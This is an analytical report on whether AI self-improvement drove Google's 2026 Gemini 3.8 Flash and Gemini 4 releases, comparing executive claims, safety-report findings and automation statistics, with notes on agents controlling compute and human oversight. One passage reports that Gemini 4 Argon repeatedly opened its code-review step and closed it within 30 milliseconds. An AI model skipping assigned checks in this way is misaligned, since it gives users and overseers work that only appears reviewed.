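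Several observers agreed that a low price had become valuable in itself. Axios had written in July that competition was moving from benchmark scores to offering the best model at the lowest price. On launch day, Willison (2026) praised Flash in *llm-gemini 0.34* as "fast, cheap, and competent" at web programming. Kilo suggested that the quietest launch of the week might be the one that mattered most to developers. Kilo had an interest in saying so because it offered 3.8 Flash in its own product, and it was defending the model's usefulness, not Google's claim about how the model was built.

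爱范儿 collected early users' tests that show why customers wanted Flash and why some still wanted a flagship. In one, 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each built four animated physics scenes from the same prompts. Flash cost $0.12 in total and took less than 70 seconds per scene, while Opus cost $1.86 and took almost five minutes on its slowest. In another, a user asked for a densely detailed model of New York. Opus's version had 1,840 trees, 3.7 Flash's had 10 and 3.8 Flash's had 6. The 3.8 Flash version also left out details the prompt had asked for, such as crosswalk stripes, and added camera settings nobody had requested. These are single trials, but a customer who wanted the full city would have paid more for Opus.

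A shortage of computing power does not by itself favour a small model. If a Pro token takes five times as much computing as a Flash token but sells for eight times the price, a company short of chips earns 60% more from each chip by selling Pro. The commercial case for Flash therefore assumes that Google had no Pro model that customers would pay such a premium for, which is again the argument that Google was behind.

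Two of Google's decisions also fit poorly with a shortage of chips. A company with more demand than it can serve would normally raise its prices, but Google had halved the price of Flash until the end of the year. Such a company would also want each task to use fewer tokens. Gemini 3.6 Flash used up to 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, according to Axios, but 3.8 Flash used about 30% more than 3.7 Flash. Google was probably trying to win developers as well as save computing. Pichai had said in May that Google lacked the coding data its competitors get from their users, and a cheap coding model is one way to attract users who would provide it.

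On this view, Google had little reason to hurry Gemini 4 and would release it only once the company could charge enough to cover the extra computing costs. The flagship might be expensive or have limited access, while most customers stayed on smaller models.

### The loops might return Google to the front

Shao also raised the possibility that Google hoped to use "RSI-like techniques" to overtake its rivals with models more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's Astra. She did not predict that it would succeed. 量子位 went slightly further, suggesting that three Flash models in six weeks might be only a prelude to something bigger.

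龙 took the idea most seriously and saw the same signal at three laboratories. Google had released 3.8 Flash. OpenAI had delayed a large reinforcement learning run because, Altman said, capabilities were rising so quickly that safety work needed time to catch up. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to expand its computing power tenfold in a year. 龙 argues that once laboratories can test hundreds of versions of a model at once, more computing power leads directly to better research and then to better models. That should favour Google, which designs its own chips. But OpenAI's delay and Safe Superintelligence's expansion don't show how much research AI was doing, and they aren't evidence about Google's loops.

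On 19 September, 钛媒体's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* ("Suspected Gemini 4 Pro leak") reported that a model thought to be Gemini 4 Pro had appeared on the comparison site Arena. The article announced that RSI was approaching, but the sighting was evidence only that the flagship might be closer to release than Android Authority had suggested.

Developing a large model is also harder to speed up than developing a Flash update. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI has begun to 'improve itself'. Are we really done for?"), an article by 无限研究所 on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that can't be accelerated limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a flagship takes ten months, four of which are a pretraining run that agents can't shorten. If agents make the other six months of work three times as fast, the total falls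 only to six months. A Flash update that reuses an existing pretrained model doesn't need that run, so the same agents might cut it from six weeks to two.

The article also reports that, as of September, AI made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind itself. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a batch of changes to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", meaning people had intervened with instructions fewer than three times. Most of the engineering still needed repeated human direction, as one would expect of a supervised loop.

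Finally, Google's competitors were pursuing the same methods, and Google could catch up only by improving faster than them. Axios reported in August that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had moved to OpenAI to lead its work on RSI. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. Even Discovery Loop, which Google was backing with money and computing power, planned to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures.

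If the loops were as powerful as the optimists hoped, Gemini 4 should arrive soon, perform at or near the frontier, and be followed by successors at shorter and shorter intervals. A strong Gemini 4 alone would not prove the optimists right, because its strength could also come from its pretraining run, which was Google's most ambitious yet.

### Where the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Google could have fallen behind because it neglected coding and ran short of computing power, and then concentrated on Flash because Flash was cheaper to change and to sell. One user in *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?* had adapted to this situation by using OpenAI's Codex and Astra to set up and check projects, and 3.8 Flash for the long-running work in between. The user chose Flash largely because they had unspent Google Cloud credits.

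The commercial explanation is harder to reconcile with the hope that Google will quickly return to the front. 龙 expected the leading laboratories to sacrifice short-term revenue and put their computing power into self-improvement. If Google built cheap models to serve more paying customers, it would be using that computing power to raise short-term revenue instead. The two aims can support each other in the longer term if revenue from Flash pays for more chips, although Sekhon had admitted in August that AI revenues did not yet cover the spending.

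## Gemini 4 and Google's stronger claims, October to December 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its first new flagship since February, on 30 September 2026, four weeks after crediting agent loops for Gemini 3.8 Flash. By 18 November it had released three more Gemini 4 models, one of which, Carbon, entered the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in first place. Google's leaders now openly described self-improvement as a cause of its models' progress, but did not say how large the effect was. In its own safety report, the company found that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole.

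### Four new models and the end of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Reports give different dates for Argon because Google launched it in two steps. On 30 September, Google announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". At first only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as announced in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places the wide release on a Wednesday, but Slashdot posted its item on 13 October, a Tuesday.

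Google released Carbon the same way. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), in VentureBeat, reported that Google announced it on 28 October, again only for Fairwind's defenders. Google had widened access by 12 November, according to *Google Just Gives the World Its Most Powerful AI Model Ever* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. Neon followed on 18 November, according to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026). Hydrogen came out at some point between Carbon and Neon.

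| Model | First announced | Wider release | Intended use | Launch price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Coding, office work, cyber defence | $2 / $10 |
| Carbon | 28 October | By 12 November | Hard problems that need long reasoning | $2 / $10 |
| Hydrogen | – | By 18 November | Fast everyday tasks | – |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | Complex programming and business work at moderate cost | $3 / $15 |

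Google held Argon back at first to allow time for safety tests, outside evaluation and safeguards, because a model that is good at finding and repairing security flaws can also help attackers. This explanation comes from *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026), an article by 爱范儿 on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Google was also taking part in the Trump administration's voluntary process for giving the government access to models before release. These steps can explain the two weeks between Argon's announcement and its wide release, but not the preceding months without a flagship.

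Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. Geo News' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters Google no longer planned to release it. SemiAnalysis's August claim that Google had cancelled the model proved right in the end, but Google has not said when it made the decision, and its website still listed the model as "coming soon" on 2 September.

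Argon is probably not 3.5 Pro under a new name. The spokesperson said it was larger than the Pro models, which fits Pichai's remark in July that the next generation would need much larger base models.

The cancellation left some customers without a replacement. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026) reports that, according to Google's developer documentation on 30 September, the only Pro model open to new users was Gemini 3.1 Pro, still officially a preview after seven months. Google recommended 3.8 Flash for new projects. In mid-September, a developer whose company uses Gemini to process very long documents in bulk had complained that the newer Flash models scored higher than the old Pro models on benchmarks but were worse at applying complicated rules to such documents. Another developer, who may have been doing different work, said that 3.8 Flash was better than 3.1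 Pro when set to high effort.

### Where Gemini 4 ranked

Argon appeared to match the best models on the day Google announced it. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and ranked first for text on the comparison site Arena. 凤凰网's *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026), an article by 新智元, also puts Argon's average cost at $1.99 per Index task, about 60% of Astra's $3.26.

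The tie did not last. By 28 October Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5.0 of the Index, with harder tests, and Franzen reports these scores:

- Gemini 4 Carbon: 59
- Claude Opus 5.5: 58
- GPT-6 Astra: 57
- Gemini 4 Argon: 50

Argon fell from a tie with Astra to seven points behind it in four weeks, apparently because the tests had changed rather than the models. Familiar kinds of question may have helped raise Argon's first score.

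Argon was also still weak at coding, the problem that had delayed 3.5 Pro. It trailed competitors on two of the four coding benchmarks that Google chose to publish at the announcement. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon首批实测曝光，手感直逼Opus 5.5*, published on Wallstreetcn's Chinese site about a week after the wide release, reported worse results from the technology publication Every. On a test of senior engineering work devised by Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, Opus 5.5 scored 85%, GPT-6 Astra 81% and Argon 21%, the lowest of eight models. Developers called Argon lazy, and in 17 of 38 benchmark runs it opened the step in which it was supposed to review its code and closed it 30 milliseconds later.

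Carbon did much better. It led the Index and had the best result in 15 of the 17 benchmark rows in Google's announcement. Franzen adds that it trailed several competitors on professional tasks and gave false answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. Its one-point lead on the Index could also be close to zero, because the Index rounds to whole numbers. Still, Google had been in tenth place in early September, and eight weeks later its model was at least level with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal reports that Gemini retook top places in AI rankings in November.

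### What employees and Brin said in October

Google's staff were trying Carbon before most customers could use Argon. Around 9 October, Hugh Langley reported for Business Insider, based on internal documents and screenshots, that employees were testing Carbon in Jetski, Google's internal coding tool. They said coding with it felt like using Opus 5.5, and some credited the new model to recursive self-improvement.

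The comparison with Opus held up well, since Carbon finished one point above Opus 5.5 on the Index three weeks later. The credit to RSI is harder to assess. An employee who uses a coding tool can judge how well it codes, but only someone who worked on the model's training would know what made it better. 爱范儿 nonetheless asked in its headline whether Google had already achieved RSI. 新智元 had asked the same thing on the morning after Argon's announcement, when it also relayed a post by a DeepMind researcher who wrote that RSI had arrived, that there was nothing left to teach the model, and that it was time to become a barista. The researcher deleted the post within moments, and 新智元 took it for a joke.

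Sergey Brin's statement carries more weight because he had pushed Google towards coding agents and could see internal results. In a round-table discussion about Argon, which Business Insider reported on 15 October, Brin said that AI had begun to help make its own successors and that the Flash models had already shown the trend. According to IT之家, he described Google as starting to step onto the RSI treadmill. 华尔街见闻 reported that he also said researchers now worked closely with the models on the next version.

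This was the first time in the public record that someone at the top of Google had connected the summer's Flash releases with RSI by name. In the launch post for 3.8 Flash, Google had written only of loops that "recursively evaluate and refine" models. But Brin described researchers working hand in hand with a model, which is assisted development or a supervised loop, since people are still doing research. "Starting" is also a modest word for a process that Google had credited six weeks earlier with helping to produce a finished model.

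Other people in the field did not think RSI had started. IT之家 cites a report that the firm Gladstone AI published that week, in which most of the researchers interviewed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, thought RSI might begin within 3 to 12 months. Brin and these researchers need not have disagreed about the facts, since they may have meant different degrees of RSI.

### The safety report on Argon

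Google's most useful evidence that autumn came from its safety staff. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes an assessment of the risks from AI that does machine-learning research. Its first finding reads: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." The second is that AI is automating some components of this research, while humans remain involved.

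"End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a better model. By Amdahl's law, agents can make one part of that path, such as coding, much faster without shortening the whole by much.

The report's figures on Google DeepMind's merge requests show both automation and its limits. The table compares requests in which AI wrote most of the code with those that AI completed with fewer than three human interventions. According to 华尔街见闻, "most" means at least three quarters. The first row's figures come from Faisal.

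| Share of merge requests | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly written by AI | about 44% | about 91% |
| Almost without human intervention | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Second row as a share of the first | 17% | 13% |

The last row assumes that AI wrote most of the code in every request it completed almost alone, which is very likely. AI's share of the writing doubled in five months, but the proportion of its work that needed little direction fell slightly. Engineers may have begun to give the agents harder tasks that required more help. Google's programmers had largely stopped writing code by hand, but they still directed the agents and had to review each change before it was merged.

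Google's account of what Argon did inside the company fits this description. Agents helped reduce the memory that Google's software uses and translate old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. 新智元 reports that Google rewrote 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel this way. Franzen notes that sensitive changes went through testing and human review. This was a large engineering project, but a safer operating system does not make Gemini more capable.

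The first level for AI research in Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires that a model has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. If Google saw no significant acceleration, by its own account that condition was not met in October. This finding is easier to believe because it contradicts a story that was helping Google with investors and recruits. But a model that reached the level would need stronger security and other precautions, so Google also had a reason not to find acceleration. The report records independent external testing in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk, though only Google can see how fast its own research is going.

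### Kavukcuoglu's podcast and the Financial Times interview

Koray Kavukcuoglu gave the clearest description of the loop in November, in "Is Gemini our path to AGI?", an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) He said agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next generations of Gemini, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) also reports. He added that people still decided the direction and that full RSI was some way off.

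An agent that controls computing power can start an experiment, read the result and start another without asking anyone for chips. Google's researchers had been queuing for computing power in May, so giving an agent control of it delegates real authority and goes well beyond having a model write code. This matches the middle degree of RSI, a supervised loop. It also matches Kavukcuoglu's forecast at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash. He expected Google to be using models to improve parts of Gemini within a year, "at least at the experimental level", and by his account it took about six months.

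Kavukcuoglu did not say how much computing the agents controlled, so his statement is consistent with either a small gain or a large one. Suppose agents get twice as much out of each chip as human researchers do. If they control 5% of the computing used for experiments, the laboratory learns 5% more than it would without them. If they control half, it learns 50% more.

The Financial Times published its interview with him on 29 November under the headline "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement". Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026) lists the interview among its sources. The headline mentions only self-improvement as a cause, but accounts of the article are more moderate, and The News International describes RSI as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal writes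 that AI now helps with designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging the next models. Architecture is notable because Kavukcuoglu had declined to discuss architectural innovation at all in September.

As with Fortune's summary line in September, the strongest wording in the interview was the newspaper's own. Faisal points out that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement" and gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Social media posts went further and announced that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Someone checked eight such claims against the newspaper's text and found support for only three.

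Still, the attribution to Google is firmer than it was in September, when "getting close" was a paraphrase of one sentence in a launch post. In November, the executive in charge of Gemini told a reporter, whatever his exact words, that AI's help in building AI was a main reason for the recent gains. He also said that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, because it feared losing control of a system more capable than people. That promise rules out some versions of a closed loop as a goal, but a company could keep a person in charge and still leave all the research to machines.

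Kavukcuoglu had reasons to stress the method. In October, Alphabet had lost about half a trillion dollars in market value in one day because investors were worried about its spending on AI. He told the Financial Times that he was "100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier", and 羅 reports that he saw Google's own chips, data centres and products as an advantage. RSI strengthens this argument, because a laboratory that can use chips to automate research gains more from owning them.

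The October safety report and the November interview are hard to reconcile. Google found no significant acceleration of its research, and less than two months later Kavukcuoglu, its head of AI, named self-improvement as a major cause of faster releases. Google has not explained the difference. The situation may have changed in between, since the report assessed Argon and the interview also covered Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Agents may also have shortened the last stages before a release without speeding up the research behind it. Or the safety staff and Kavukcuoglu may have had different standards for what counts as a large effect.

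### What Google left unmeasured

Google has published no figure for how much of Gemini 4's improvement came from AI. The only published number for AI's effect on Gemini's training is still the 1% cut in training time from AlphaEvolve's faster code, reported in May 2025. Google has disclosed the share of code that AI writes, but not the share of experiments that agents propose, the share of computing they control, how often their ideas reach a released model, or whether each new Gemini is better than the last at this work. It published no technical report with Carbon and gave no parameter count, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the model's size.

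Training a flagship model a second time without the agents' contributions would cost too much. Google could afford that comparison on a Flash model, although the result might not apply exactly to Argon or Carbon.

Two competitors published figures that come closer. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers research as well as code, and repeating it shows a trend. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. A laboratory could give AI the easiest quarter of its research and progress no faster.

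In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI instead published a measure of results, a record of its pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so a lower loss means a better model. The evaluation organization METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

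If AI were speeding up AI research, one would expect an acceleration of that kind. But a much larger training budget, better data or a new idea from a human researcher would also lower the loss, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI was the cause. OpenAI itself wrote that an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining could conceivably come in 2027. Anthropic has published an estimate of AI's contribution but not of its effect on speed, while OpenAI has reported a change in speed without estimating how much of it was due to AI. Google has published neither for Gemini as a whole, and its one finding on speed is that there had been no significant change by October.

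### How the September explanations fared

Those who thought Google was simply behind were right about Argon, which arrived months after the promised flagship was due, did poorly in Every's engineering test and fell well short of Astra on the new Index. They did not expect Carbon four weeks later. A company as slow as Bloomberg's sources had described in July should not have gone from tenth place to first in eight weeks, so either the August reorganization had worked or bureaucracy had never been the main obstacle.

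The commercial explanation fit events less well. If Google had preferred cheap models to a flagship, it would not have hurried Gemini 4 and would have charged a high price for it. Instead it announced Argon within a month of 3.8 Flash and sold both Argon and Carbon at an introductory price of $2 and $10 per million tokens, which was due to double later. Reuters did observe that Google had shifted in recent months from promoting Gemini's capabilities to promoting its low cost, but it now looks as if Google did this because it was waiting for a better model.

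The optimists had expected Gemini 4 to come soon, perform near the frontier and have quick successors, and all three happened. This outcome fits well with 爱范儿's description of Flash as a development branch, where Google tests methods cheaply before applying them to larger models. It also fits the hope that loops would return Google to the front. The title of Oreskovic's (2026) Fortune newsletter, *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*, echoed that hope two days after Argon's announcement.

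Faisal's phrase "four models in five weeks" makes the pace sound more impressive than it was. He counts from Argon's wide release, but the four releases took seven weeks from its first announcement. Before that announcement, Google had gone 223 days without a new model above the Flash class, since releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Over the whole period from then to 18 November, the four models average one every 68 days. A long delay followed by a burst of releases can come from a backlog of nearly finished work.

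The four models were not successive generations either. Hydrogen is the fast model and Neon the middle one, and developers commonly make such versions from the same pretrained base or by distilling a larger model. Only the step from Argon to Carbon was clearly the kind of improvement that a self-improving loop should produce, and part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that Google trained Carbon to work longer before stopping. Testers who compared the two on Arena in October found Carbon two to four times slower, depending on the task. This evidence is shaky, because both models appeared under Argon's name and the testers had identified Carbon by its slowness. But Argon's best-known fault was that it stopped too early. Raising it from low to high effort made it take only 1.7 times as long, compared with 18 times for Opus 5.5. Training a model to keep working would make it slower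 and much better at long tasks, whether people or an AI designed the training.

Those tests also showed uneven improvement. Carbon was outstanding at three-dimensional scenes, where a wrong calculation visibly breaks the picture, but no better than before at the look of web pages, which depends on taste. 新智元 attributes this to the difference between work that a program can check and work that needs human feedback. As with 3.8 Flash, ordinary reinforcement learning would explain this pattern as well as automated loops would.

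Most importantly, several changes that could have produced a strong Gemini 4 happened at once. By July, Google had started its most ambitious pretraining run, on a larger model. It also moved researchers and computing power into coding, changed the leadership of DeepMind and gave agents a larger part in the work. The pretraining run was under way well before Google credited any loop with refining Gemini, and a much bigger base model would have been expected to beat 3.8 Flash even without any help from agents. Gemini 4's success therefore makes it more likely that the loops were useful, because a failure would have counted against them, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.
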